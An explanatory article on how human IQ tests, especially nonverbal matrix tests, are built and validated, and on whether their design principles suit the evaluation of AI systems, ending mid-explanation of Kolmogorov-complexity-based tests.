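# Can the design principles of human IQ tests be used to evaluate AI systems?

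## How human IQ tests work and why some leave out words and facts

An intelligence test is a standardized set of questions or puzzles, called items, that psychologists use to compare people's mental abilities. The result is usually an intelligence quotient, or IQ, a number that shows how one person's score compares with other people's. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first such test in 1905, a series of 30 brief tasks for schoolchildren in Paris. Many later tests relied heavily on vocabulary and general knowledge. Nonverbal tests instead use items made of shapes or patterns, which their designers hoped people could solve with little language or schooling.

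*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the idea of giving human intelligence tests to artificial intelligence (AI) systems back to a 1964 proposal by Green. Around the same time, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in the tests. Later researchers, most of them since 2018, modeled new tests for AI systems on nonverbal human tests. Judging whether this design works for AI systems first requires understanding how it works for people.

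### From items to an IQ

A test designer begins with a construct, the unobserved ability that the test should measure, such as abstract reasoning. They then write items that seem to require it and try them out on a sample of people. An item that everyone or no one solves can't distinguish between people. *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) describes this process for the Army Beta, a test for US recruits in the First World War. Its creators dropped some subtests at the trial stage because too many men scored zero on them. They also shortened the time limits, because with more time the test was too easy to distinguish among the low scorers it was designed for.

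Scores should also be reliable, meaning that the same person gets roughly the same result each time. Validity, which is harder to establish, is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Testers often look for this evidence by checking whether scores agree with other measures. Army Beta scores correlated at 0.81 with scores on the Army Alpha, the companion test for men who could read English, and at 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet, a leading individual test of the time. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) These correlations show that the tests put people in much the same order, but they don't establish what the tests measure.

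The last step is norming, which turns raw scores into ranks or IQ points by comparing them with those of a sample from a defined population. For *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) gathered data from the manuals of 122 test batteries. They describe norm samples as representing a specific population at a specific time, such as the United States population as recorded in a census from about when the test was developed.

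The original IQ really was a quotient. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so that an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. The method makes little sense for adults, whose reasoning scores do not keep climbing with each birthday. Modern tests use the spread of scores within an age group instead:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − mean) / SD

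Here x is the person's raw score, and the mean and standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread) come from the norm sample. Someone at the mean gets 100, and about two-thirds of the population falls between 85 and 115. The constants are conventions. For example, the psychologist Raymond Cattell gave one of his nonverbal tests an SD of 24, so a performance two SDs above the mean gets 130 on the usual scale and 148 on his.

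If a child solves 35 of the 65 problems in the trial version of John Raven's matrices test, described in *Matrix Tests* (1940), the child's IQ depends on the age group used for comparison. The 178 children aged 13 to 14 in Raven's sample had a mean score of 42.5 and a standard deviation of 10.3, so a child of that age would have an IQ of 100 + 15 × (35 − 42.5) / 10.3, or about 89. The 53 children aged 8 to 9 had a mean of 20.6 and a standard deviation of 7.0, so a child of that age with the same score would have an IQ of 100 + 15 × (35 − 20.6) / 7.0, or about 131. If scores follow a normal curve, the older child scored higher than about 23 percent of children that age, and the younger child scored higher than about 98 percent.

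These groups are too small for real norms, and Raven reported no IQs for this test. He sorted people into five classes by percentile, and the two children would fall into his classes for "definitely below average" and "intellectually superior". An IQ can be interpreted only relative to a specified population. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, point out that IQs are also ordinal, so they show who ranks above whom but not how much intelligence anyone has.

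### One general factor and many abilities

The practice of summarizing a person's intelligence as one number goes back to a pattern in school marks. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys' rankings at a preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell musical pitches apart. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French.

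The table's regularity was more striking than the signs of its correlations. Suppose that performance in every subject depends to some degree on a single common ability. Statisticians call that degree the subject's loading. If nothing else connects the subjects, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. The ratio of the classics correlation to the mathematics correlation should then be the same for every other subject. Classics correlates with French at 0.83 and mathematics does at 0.67, a ratio of 1.24. The ratio is 1.22 for English and 1.24 for music, but pitch discrimination fits less well, at 1.47. Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual activity correlate because all are "saturated with some common fundamental Function".

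Psychologists now call this the g factor, the common factor they extract from the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes this statistical g from the brain mechanism that might produce it. No one has yet identified such a mechanism. Statistical g describes how people differ from one another. Psychologists cannot extract it from one person's scores, because calculating the correlations requires scores from many people.

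A single factor also hides the difference between working out an answer and already knowing it. Cattell drew that line in 1943, with considerable help from Donald Hebb, as Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, shows from their letters. Hebb had been testing patients after brain surgery. One man who had lost much of his right temporal lobe scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests and below the mean on tests without language, and anyone who had given him only the Stanford-Binet would have taken his intelligence for intact. Hebb spoke of intelligence A and B. Cattell's names for the two kinds were the ones that lasted:

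- Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Cattell described it as a general ability to perceive relations between things, "new or old", which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines.
- Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use acquired knowledge and language. Cattell had in mind habits of judgment in a particular field that people first form through fluid ability and can later use without fresh insight.

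Any test score reflects both fluid and crystallized ability. In Cattell's account, fluid ability dominates in children, while adults' best performances come from crystallized ability.

Later researchers added more categories. In 1999 the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded John Horn, who had extended Cattell's theory, and John Carroll, who had built his own three-level model, to accept a common name for their work, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The version that Niileksela and colleagues use has g at the top, 17 broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow abilities below those. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge (the successor to crystallized intelligence), short-term working memory, visual processing and processing speed. Researchers still disagree about what g is. Horn regarded it as a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain,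 while Carroll thought it might well have one, though he allowed that it could be a "mathematical artifact".

A nonverbal puzzle test mainly measures fluid reasoning, so how well it represents intelligence as a whole depends on how closely fluid reasoning correlates with g. Knowledge matters too, since Niileksela and colleagues found that both fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge were among the most consistent predictors of mathematical skill across their 122 batteries.

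### Taking out language and schooling

The US Army made a test without written language because many draftees could not read English, and a written test would have shown only that. Camps used different rules to decide who was literate, most often whether a man could read a newspaper and write a letter home. Men judged illiterate took the Army Beta, 483,469 of them between April 1918 and January 1919. Examiners explained the tasks in pantomime and simple commands. The men traced paths through mazes, counted the cubes in a drawing, continued rows of X's and O's, replaced digits with symbols, checked pairs of long numbers for differences, drew the missing part of a picture and showed how given shapes fit together into a square.

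The Army Beta required no reading, but test takers still had to know digits and everyday objects. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould later mocked its picture items, including one of a phonograph without its horn that stumped his students at Harvard. In an article written to rebut Gould, Warne and colleagues argue that he never explained why such pictures should have been especially hard for illiterate or foreign-born men.

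Raven, working in England in the 1930s, went further and took out the objects. He objected that no one could satisfactorily define what Binet-type tests measured, or be sure that all test takers had had an equal chance to pick up the necessary information. He wanted to measure what Spearman called eduction, which has three phases: noticing the features of things, working out the relations between them, and using a relation to produce something missing. He thought meaningless figures were the best material for this. In his Progressive Matrices, the test taker sees a design with a piece cut out and picks the piece that completes it.

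The published test has 60 items in five sets of twelve. Each set starts with nearly self-evident items and gets harder, so the order of the items trains test takers without verbal instructions. They can answer by pointing. Raven reported satisfactory results with deaf children and with Spanish refugees.

Raven also gave the test to 131 children alongside a revision of the Binet scale. The two ratings differed by more than one of his five classes in only eight cases, which he thought were the most revealing. Three children had Binet IQs above 130 but average matrix scores; all three were fluent talkers who had failed at secondary school. Four others had superior matrix scores and Binet IQs between 90 and 109. According to a note, the mother of one of these four had shut him in a bedroom and kept him from school. A few case histories interpreted after the scores were known are weak evidence,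 but they show that Raven wanted the test to find reasoning ability that a poor education had hidden.

Cattell pursued the same aim with a test he called "culture-free". His 1940 version had seven nonverbal subtests and used worked examples instead of spoken instructions. When he and his coworkers compared American-born and immigrant children on four tests, his ranked second most culture-free, behind an existing set of performance tasks. A culture-free test would contain nothing that people learn from their surroundings. Cattell called a later version, published in 1949, "Culture Fair", a more modest term for a test that may contain such things if everyone has had the same chance to learn them.

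### A matrix item, step by step

Raven's harder items often use a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty. A simple item of this type could look like this.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | one white circle | two white squares | three white triangles |
| **Middle row** | one gray square | two gray triangles | three gray circles |
| **Bottom row** | one black triangle | two black circles | ? |

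Beneath the grid are several answer choices. They include three black squares, three black triangles, two black squares and three gray squares.

The test taker first has to notice that the cells vary in the number, shade and shape of their figures. Each feature takes three values, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 different cells are possible. The number of figures rises from one to three along each row, so the missing cell must hold three, which leaves nine possibilities. Shade stays the same within a row, so the figures must be black, which leaves three. The rule for shape is less obvious, and it is that each shape appears in one cell of every row. The bottom row already has a triangle and circles, so the answer is three black squares. The right-hand column confirms this, since each shape also appears in one of its cells.

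The other choices each break a single rule. Three black triangles have the wrong shape, two black squares have the wrong number, and three gray squares have the wrong shade. A person who has found only two of the three rules has to guess. Designers can make the puzzles harder by adding rules or by making them less obvious, for example by making the third cell in a row show the first two laid on top of each other.

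No step requires words or facts learned in school, but the test taker does need to see the figures and count to three. It also helps to assume that the grid is organized in rows and columns, that its designer gave it a regular pattern, and that exactly one answer choice counts as correct.

### The argument for using such items on machines

AI researchers have borrowed from these tests in two ways. In 2003, Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed using the human tests unchanged. Under their "Psychometric AI", as Besold and colleagues summarize it, an agent is intelligent if and only if it does well on all established, validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. Chollet rejects direct reuse because developers can study the published items and write the solutions into a program. He would keep the design principle by giving machines tasks that are new to both the system and its developers,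 and by leaving out crystallized abilities such as reading and writing.

The reasoning behind the borrowed principle comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowledge can buy skill. Developers can raise a system's score on a known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, without making the system any better at tasks that no one prepared it for.
2. Stripping the knowledge out of a task leaves abstraction, the ability to find a rule in unfamiliar material and apply it.
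3. Abstraction is central to general intelligence.
4. Therefore stripped-down tasks measure machine intelligence better than tasks that reward knowledge.

Chollet uses chess to show that a system can be skilled without having general ability. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have learned other things the same way, whereas a chess program's skill may come entirely from the people who wrote it. Raven and Cattell tried to isolate abstraction in humans by removing knowledge from their tests. Raven considered abstraction central to intelligence because he held that his items depend on logical thought, "the essential factor in all intelligent conduct", and Spearman's correlations supported the idea that one ability contributes to many tasks. Chollet reaches a similar view from his definition of intelligence as how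 efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The argument also has a hidden premise: the takers share a background, and the test can hold that background constant. A formula that Cattell and his coworkers published in 1941, which Brown reprints, shows where it enters. They wrote a person's performance P on an intelligence test as a sum:

P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K

G is inborn general ability, and dG is what the environment has added to it. The term c represents how close the person's upbringing is to the test designers' culture, and t represents familiarity with tests. The remaining terms cover passing states such as fatigue (f), as well as motivation (fv), chance error (e) and special abilities (K).

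If two people grew up in similar surroundings and have taken similar numbers of tests, c and t are the same for both and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Apart from the smaller terms, the result is the difference in their general ability. This is how a nonverbal test can work even though no item is free of all learned content. A matrix item can require counting to three, for example, as long as every taker can do it. If c or t differs between two takers, the difference in their scores mixes ability with background, and the two can't be separated from the scores alone.

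The argument applies to a machine only if the machine sees, counts and expects rows and columns roughly as the people in the norm sample do, and has had no more practice on matrices than they had. Psychologists assume that people do not train for intelligence tests, and Chollet considers such assumptions difficult to enforce for machines.

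## What nonverbal tests achieved in people

Scores on nonverbal tests rose through most of the 20th century, and they rose faster than scores on vocabulary and general knowledge. If nonverbal items left out what people learn from their surroundings, successive generations should have got similar scores on them, despite growing up with different schools and surroundings.

### Rising scores

The intelligence researcher James Flynn recalls in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that a letter he opened in November 1984 showed enormous IQ gains among Dutch men in a single generation. In 1987 he published evidence of gains in 14 nations, the largest of them on Raven's matrices. Psychologists now call this rise the Flynn effect. It does not show up in ordinary IQs because each new norm sample resets the average to 100, so researchers have to compare how different generations do on the same test.

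Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people in total. The tests dated from 1909 to 2013. Average gains depended on what the test required:

| Type of test | Typical items | IQ points per year | Points over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | matrices, number series | 0.41 | about 12 |
| Spatial | mentally rotating objects | 0.30 | 9 |
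| Full-scale | a mixture | 0.28 | about 8 |
| Crystallized | vocabulary, general knowledge | 0.21 | about 6 |

At the fluid rate, someone who would get an IQ of 100 against current norms would get about 112 against norms 30 years old.

The gains varied by period and place. Fluid scores rose by 0.93 points a year between 1924 and 1935 but by only 0.22 a year after 1985, and crystallized gains almost stopped after 1987. Pietschnig and Voracek review earlier studies suggesting that gains had ended in Norway and Sweden and perhaps reversed in Denmark and Finland. Poorer places could still see large gains. *IQ on the Rise* reports an increase in a rural part of Kenya between 1984 and 1998, which was again largest on Raven's matrices.

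The designers of nonverbal tests would have expected the opposite. People pick up vocabulary and general knowledge from schools, books and conversation, so a century of cultural change should have affected vocabulary and general knowledge scores most. Flynn thought that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence.

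Biological explanations do not account well for the rise in scores. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, point out that the rise also appeared between brothers in 69,000 Norwegian families, which rules out genetic change there. Better nutrition may have helped, but dietary supplements have small effects on scores, and improvements in diet do not match the gains well in time or place. Learning is the obvious alternative, though it is hard to see what anyone could learn that would help with problems made of meaningless figures. Answering that requires knowing how people solve such problems.

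### How people solve matrix items

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, studied a hard version of Raven's test for able adults. Twelve university students talked aloud as they worked through 34 problems, and a device tracked where they looked. The researchers found that almost all the problems used one or more of five rules:

- **Constant in a row:** a feature keeps the same value across a row but changes between rows.
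- **Progression:** a feature such as size or number rises or falls in steps.
- **Addition or subtraction:** combining the figures in two cells, or removing one from the other, gives the third.
- **Distribution of three values:** each of three values appears once in every row.
- **Distribution of two values:** a figure appears in two cells of a row and is missing from the other.

The example in the previous section has a constant shade, a progression in number and a distribution of three shapes (circles, squares and triangles).

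The students solved each problem in small steps, comparing cells in pairs, working out one rule, and then going back over the same rows for another. On average, they scanned rows or columns about 7 times in problems with one rule, 11 times with two and 25 times with three. They also had to decide how to match figures across cells. If one cell holds a shaded square and the next holds a shaded triangle and a white square, either figure in the second cell could correspond to the first, and a wrong guess means starting again.

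The number of rules alone accounted for 57 percent of the variation in error rates between problems. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that extra rules make a problem harder mainly because the solver must track more things. They called this goal management, which involves splitting a task into subgoals, holding them in working memory, and remembering which ones are finished.

Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it normally requires finding a strategy, but they taught 45 students the strategy beforehand and gave them practice, so the students mostly had to keep track of subgoals. Errors on the puzzle still correlated with errors on Raven's test at 0.77, close to the correlation usually found when people take Raven's test twice.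 This is strong evidence that working memory matters, but it does not rule out a role for abstraction. The students still had to recognize when the strategy applied to a new arrangement of disks, and Carpenter and colleagues thought that some shared abstraction probably contributed to the correlation.

The researchers also wrote two programs that simulated the students. FAIRAVEN performed like the median student and BETTERAVEN like one of the best. BETTERAVEN managed goals better and had the distribution-of-two-values rule, which FAIRAVEN lacked. Neither program could process images, so the researchers gave them hand-coded descriptions of the figures. They also gave them a list of possible rules. They defended this by arguing that the students had no trouble seeing the figures and could all describe most of the rules, so neither ability explained why some students scored higher. Raven's test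 therefore depends on some abilities that it does not measure in these students, because they all have them.

### What later generations may have learned

Fox and Mitchum built on this account to explain the Flynn effect. They proposed that people born more recently have learned to look for relations that are not visible in the figures themselves. A letter puzzle shows what they mean:

XYZ is to ZXY as WXW is to YY_

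The missing letter is X. In the first half, X, Y and Z each appear twice. In the second half, W and Y appear twice, but X appears only once. Nothing about the letter X suggests that it is half of a pair. A solver who only matches like with like will make little progress, whereas one who expects a hidden relation will keep trying different relations. Pairing is a familiar idea, and it is also the distribution-of-two-values rule behind some of Raven's hardest items.

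If the proposal is right, later generations should have improved most on items whose matching parts look different or sit in different positions. Fox and Mitchum compared pass rates for the 36 items of the advanced test in two groups of young adults, 2,256 born around 1940 and 1,611 born around 1990. The groups had similar overall pass rates, at 60 and 63 percent, but the younger generation's advantage was concentrated on items with dissimilar parts. The correlation between dissimilarity and the change in pass rate was 0.60 after controlling for the number of rules. More rules made items harder for both groups, but the number of rules had no clear relation to the change in pass rate (−0.10).

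The groups differed in more than birth year. The older group consisted of British air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers, and the younger group consisted of university students in four other countries. Still, the pattern appeared in each of the five samples in the younger group. Because the overall pass rates were so close, the comparison shows a change in what people were good at, but not how much of the Flynn effect this change explains.

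In a second study, Fox and Mitchum used statistical models of individual answers and found that equal scores did not mean the same thing in both generations. People from the earlier generation had worked out more rules than people from the later one with the same score. The test therefore lacked measurement invariance, the property that test-takers with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of item scores, whatever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores between generations is not simply a difference in reasoning ability.

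### Schooling and practice

People who stay in school longer have higher IQs, but that could be because able children stay longer. Researchers use natural experiments to separate the two explanations. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, and different areas made the change at different times. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a comparison of more than 100,000 men tested at 19 on entering military service, which estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each additional year of school.

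Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets with over 600,000 people for *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018). The estimated gain from an extra year of education depended on the kind of study. Comparing children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school gave 5.23 IQ points, and changes in the length of compulsory schooling gave 2.06. Studies that followed people through later education and adjusted for their earlier scores gave 1.20. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education* questions whether this last effect exists. An earlier test score is an imperfect measure of ability, so adjusting for it can leave some of the original difference in place, which makes this design weaker than those used for children.

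These figures cover many kinds of test, so schooling might have raised only the verbal scores. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) checked this in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* by comparing 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 who differed in months of schooling. Schooling improved fluid intelligence as well as crystallized intelligence and working memory. Evidently, schooling can affect scores even on tests whose items require no school knowledge.

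Schooling cannot fully explain the Flynn effect. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies that found large gains after controlling for education, and others that found gains in children too young for school. More schooling also doesn't readily explain why fluid scores rose faster than crystallized ones.

Practice with the items also affects scores. Carpenter and colleagues expected extensive practice to make goal management on Raven's problems routine, and they cite an experiment in which teaching sixth graders a general strategy for the test raised their scores. Familiar symbols also make the items easier. Fox and Mitchum describe a study by Meo, Roberts and Marucci, who rebuilt Raven's items with the same relations but different symbols. The original figures were hardest, invented letter-like symbols were easier, and ordinary letters were easiest. A letter gives the solver a ready-made label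 for the parts that belong together, but only if the solver knows the alphabet.

### Taking the tests to other cultures

The psychologist Patricia Greenfield (1997) argues in *You Can't Take It With You* that ability tests depend on conventions about what counts as a good answer, what questions are for and which information is relevant. People who do not share those conventions may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Cross-cultural psychologists have often assumed that a test will work elsewhere if someone translates the instructions, a local person administers it and the content is familiar, but Greenfield argues that these steps are not enough.

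One of her examples is a 1960s experiment with Kpelle people in Liberia. Researchers gave them 20 objects from four categories, including food and tools, and expected them to sort by category. The participants instead paired objects that were used together, such as a knife and a potato, and often explained that a wise man would do it this way. When the exasperated researchers finally asked how a fool would do it, the participants sorted the objects into four categories of five. They were able to sort by category but did not consider it intelligent.

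In Senegal, Greenfield found that the wording of a question affected whether Wolof children who had not been to school answered it. After pouring water from a short beaker into a tall one, she asked them why they thought the amount was the same or different, and they said nothing. When she asked why the water was the same or different, they gave reasons as articulate as those of children in Geneva. Wolof children who had been to school could answer either version.

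The case closest to matrix tests comes from Zinacantec Maya people in Mexico, most of whom had little or no schooling. Greenfield and Childs showed them a striped pattern of colored sticks in a frame and asked them to continue it, and they did so very competently. The researchers then drew a pattern on paper and offered three other drawings to choose from. Children put their choice on top of the original, turned it around or piled up all four papers. They seemed to treat the drawings as building materials, since it made little sense to hand someone wrong answers to reject.

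Raven's test takers could answer by pointing, but they still had to understand why the test included wrong answers. Greenfield concludes that no multiple-choice test can be fair to every culture, whatever its content. She also cites Dague's 1972 review of results from Africa and Madagascar, where Raven's scores rose with years of schooling and fell with time since leaving school. Abler children may have stayed in school longer, so this pattern alone doesn't show that schooling raised scores, but it is consistent with the natural experiments. The Maya example is better evidence that the format was the problem, because the same people succeeded with similar patterns when they could build the answer.

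Greenfield allows that a translated ability test may be perfectly valid where two cultures define intelligence in the same way. She expects highly educated people from different countries to share most of the conventions that tests require, and she thinks formal education is probably the main influence on how far a group is from the culture of testing.

### Raven's matrices and general intelligence

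Scores on Raven's matrices cannot reflect general ability (g) alone if they also depend on schooling, practice and format. Some psychologists have nevertheless treated the test as a pure measure of g. According to Gignac's *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015), a pure measure would need a remarkably high correlation with g, nothing further in common with a narrower group of tests, such as tests of fluid reasoning, and almost no reliable variation specific to itself.

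These conditions are hard to meet. The variance a test shares with g is the square of its correlation with g, so even a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36 percent of the variance to other causes. Some of that would be random error, but variance from skill at matrices in particular, or at fluid reasoning in general, would also count against purity. Gignac describes the earlier research on the question as very mixed and rejects the claim that Raven's is pure. One matrix test is therefore a poor substitute for several different kinds of test when estimating g.

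An impure measure can still be a good one. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* describes Raven's as the "accepted best measure" of g. Carpenter and colleagues cite an analysis of varied ability tests taken by 241 high school students. The analysts mapped the tests, placing those with higher correlations closer together. Raven's was near the center, surrounded by other complex reasoning tests, including some with words or numbers. Simpler tests lay toward the edges, clustered by content. Raven's matrices thus have a good deal in common with reasoning tests that look very different.

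Psychologists disagree on this ranking. Pietschnig and Voracek assumed, based on earlier research, that crystallized tests reflect g most closely and fluid tests least. They report larger gains on tests less related to g, which might suggest that general intelligence rose less than the scores did. But because they classified whole types of test by their relation to g in advance, this result largely repeats their finding that fluid scores rose more than crystallized ones.

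The Flynn effect is also less of a problem for comparisons between people of the same generation. Charles Graham (2001) notes in a summary of the research that the effect shows how hard it is to compare scores across time but provides little evidence about their validity within one period. If everyone in a population has gained about the same amount from schools and modern life, their ranking stays the same. Raven's scores correlate with measures of intellectual achievement, and IQs more generally correlate with job performance, health and longevity.

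Leaving out words makes testing fairer to people who are deaf, cannot read or do not speak the tester's language. Their scores still depend on what they have learned, so comparisons are most trustworthy among people with similar schooling and experience of tests. An experiment with 425 US Navy recruits, which Carpenter and colleagues describe, suggests that testers can sometimes provide part of that experience. Among recruits with low scores, Raven's results had almost no correlation with a broad aptitude battery (0.08). The correlation rose to 0.43 when the researchers presented the problems in a training program that discouraged guesswork and other shortcuts. The training made no difference to the correlation among higher scorers, who presumably already approached the problems analytically.

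## The small program that passed IQ tests, and tests derived from computation theory

The first programs to take intelligence tests appeared in the early 1960s. Evans's ANALOGY solved geometric analogies, and a program by Simon and Kotovsky completed series of letters. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues explain in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* that these researchers wanted to understand how people solve such problems and what makes some harder than others. Bringsjord and Schimanski write in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that ANALOGY was the largest Lisp program in the world in the mid-1960s. AI researchers then lost interest in test items for about twenty years.

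In a 2003 paper on "psychometric AI", Bringsjord and Schimanski tried to put the tests at the center of the field. They expected some readers to find a definition of AI based on test scores "preposterously narrow" and replied that the tests are richer than people suppose. In a later statement, which Besold and colleagues quote, Bringsjord includes tests of mechanical ability and of artistic and literary creativity. Besold and colleagues object that some people, such as Stephen Hawking, do poorly on some of these tests without anyone doubting their intelligence.

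In the same year, Pritika Sanghi, an undergraduate at Monash University in Australia, and David Dowe, a computer scientist there, described a program that supported the opposite view. It scored close to an average IQ, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

### An average IQ from 960 lines of code

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, observed that IQ tests reuse the same few types of item. They listed nine, including number series, coding puzzles, odd-one-out questions and pictures. Sanghi wrote the program, about 960 lines of Perl, as a student project in a quarter of a semester. It handled only number or letter series and word completion. The 2003 paper lists gaps in the middle of a series as not yet implemented, but a later account by Dowe includes them.

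One word-completion item gives the beginnings *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, and the test-taker must find two letters that complete all of them. The answer is *de*, for *made*, *fade* and *charade*. The program searched a list of 25,143 words by brute force for an ending that completed all three beginnings, so it didn't need to know what the words meant.

For series, the program first looked for keywords. A question with "insert", "what" or "which" in it, along with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", was probably a series question, and the characters in the series showed whether it used numbers or letters. The program then checked the series against rules that Sanghi had built in because IQ tests use them often. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, give examples of series it could solve:

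| Series | Rule | Next number |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | add 3 | 19 |
| 3, 6, 12, 24 | multiply by 2 | 48 |
| 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 | double the amount added each time | 65 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 | add the last two numbers | 21 |
| 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19 | add the last two numbers, then 2 more | 32 |

In the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, the differences between neighbors are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Neither the differences nor the ratios are constant, so checks for a fixed step and a fixed multiplier both fail. But each difference is twice the one before, so the next difference must be 32, and the next number is 33 + 32 = 65. This takes only school arithmetic once someone has thought of looking at the differences.

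When the program could not handle an item, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, which is a quarter of a point on a question with four options. Its IQ averaged 96.27 across twelve tests, against a human average of about 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who wrote a popular book of them, and 108, 84, 60 and 59 on four tests from the web.

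These scores somewhat overstate the program's ability. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a form it could read, so people did part of the work. They had also drawn up their list of item types by studying tests from the same sources. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo say that the program passed tests it had not seen beforehand, which may be true of the individual questions, but its author already knew the formats. The scores also depended heavily on the test. Sanghi and Dowe had written that a program shouldn't be specific to one test, since it would be abnormal to score over 120 on one and under 50 on another. Their program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, which is not far short of that gap.

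The tests are still a poor measure of machine intelligence, because a program with almost no general ability scored above 100 on eight of the twelve without handling most of the item types. Sanghi and Dowe accepted that some readers might call the program intelligent. They also suggested that IQ tests are easy to automate because administering them takes so little intelligence. An examiner asks fixed questions and ignores the earlier answers. In the Turing test, by contrast, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine in writing to find out which is which, and can follow up on anything either of them writes.

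The program did well on tests that focused on mathematics, patterns and logic, and badly on those that relied on general knowledge and language. The easiest items for it were therefore those that required the least knowledge, such as number series, which are fluid items like matrices. Sanghi had done the abstraction in advance by working out which kinds of rule test designers like, so the program only had to find the one that fitted. This matters for nonverbal testing because the argument for borrowing its design assumes that items requiring little knowledge measure only abstraction.

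### A challenge from psychology

In February 2011, Watson, IBM's question-answering system, won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* Douglas Detterman, the editor of the psychology journal *Intelligence*, thought an IQ test would measure such a system better. In *A challenge to Watson* (2011), he offered to have experts on human intelligence build a unique battery of tests that would give any computer an actual IQ.

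The challenge had two levels. At the first level, programmers could give the computer data along with algorithms, written after the fact, for organizing it. At the second, they would have to supply every algorithm before the data, and the information would have to organize itself, as Detterman held it does in people. Only a computer that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent". Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

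Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, replied in the same journal that someone already had. They agreed with Detterman that IQ tests are better measures of machines than chess or quiz shows. But they thought the Perl program might qualify for the first level, that its success on unseen tests brought it closer to the second, and that it could at least serve as a baseline. They also had three further objections that don't depend on the program's details.

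One problem is how psychologists would choose the items. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were sure that psychologists could assemble a battery that the average person would pass and the Perl program would fail. Programmers would then improve the program, the psychologists would need harder items, and the cycle would repeat. The same thing happens with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA is by definition a task that most people can do and current machines can't, so its designers must replace it whenever machines catch up. Reading warped letters distinguishes people from machines without measuring anyone's intelligence. If test designers select items because machines fail them, the battery will show what machines can't yet do, but the items may be unrelated to how well a test measures intelligence in people.

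Another difficulty is that an IQ places someone within a defined population, and machines have no such population. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous", because a machine can behave in any way its programmers and computing resources allow. Psychologists also judge how hard an item is by how many people in a population solve it, but someone could write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. Machines could still be scored against human norms, but Besold and colleagues point out that some would then get scores such as 20 or 524, and it is unclear what either would mean.

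Some comparisons with people are still useful. If the Perl program scores 112.5 on a test with sound norms, it has outscored most people on those items. But the norms can't justify inferring the program's general ability from its rank, as psychologists normally do for a person.

The remaining objection is about that step. Tests of quite different kinds can all measure human intelligence provided that they correlate with g, and the strength of that correlation is called a test's g loading. Nobody can calculate loadings for machines without a population of machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that human loadings cannot be used instead, because loadings do not carry over from one population to a very different one. Arithmetic, which machines do well, has a relatively low loading in people, which fits the idea that high loadings mark the tasks that require real intelligence. Two other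 tasks do not fit it. Series completion has a very high loading in people, but 960 lines of Perl can do it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, but most machines could not do it at the time. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo left open whether machines have a g factor of their own.

### Difficulty without a population

If test designers can't use a population's results to measure how hard an item is, they have to work out its difficulty from the item itself. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado had published a test of this kind, the C-test, in 1998. Its items are letter series like those in some IQ tests, but the designers calculated each item's difficulty before anyone tried it.

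The calculation starts from Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how far a string of symbols can be compressed. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, define it as the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string on a given computer:

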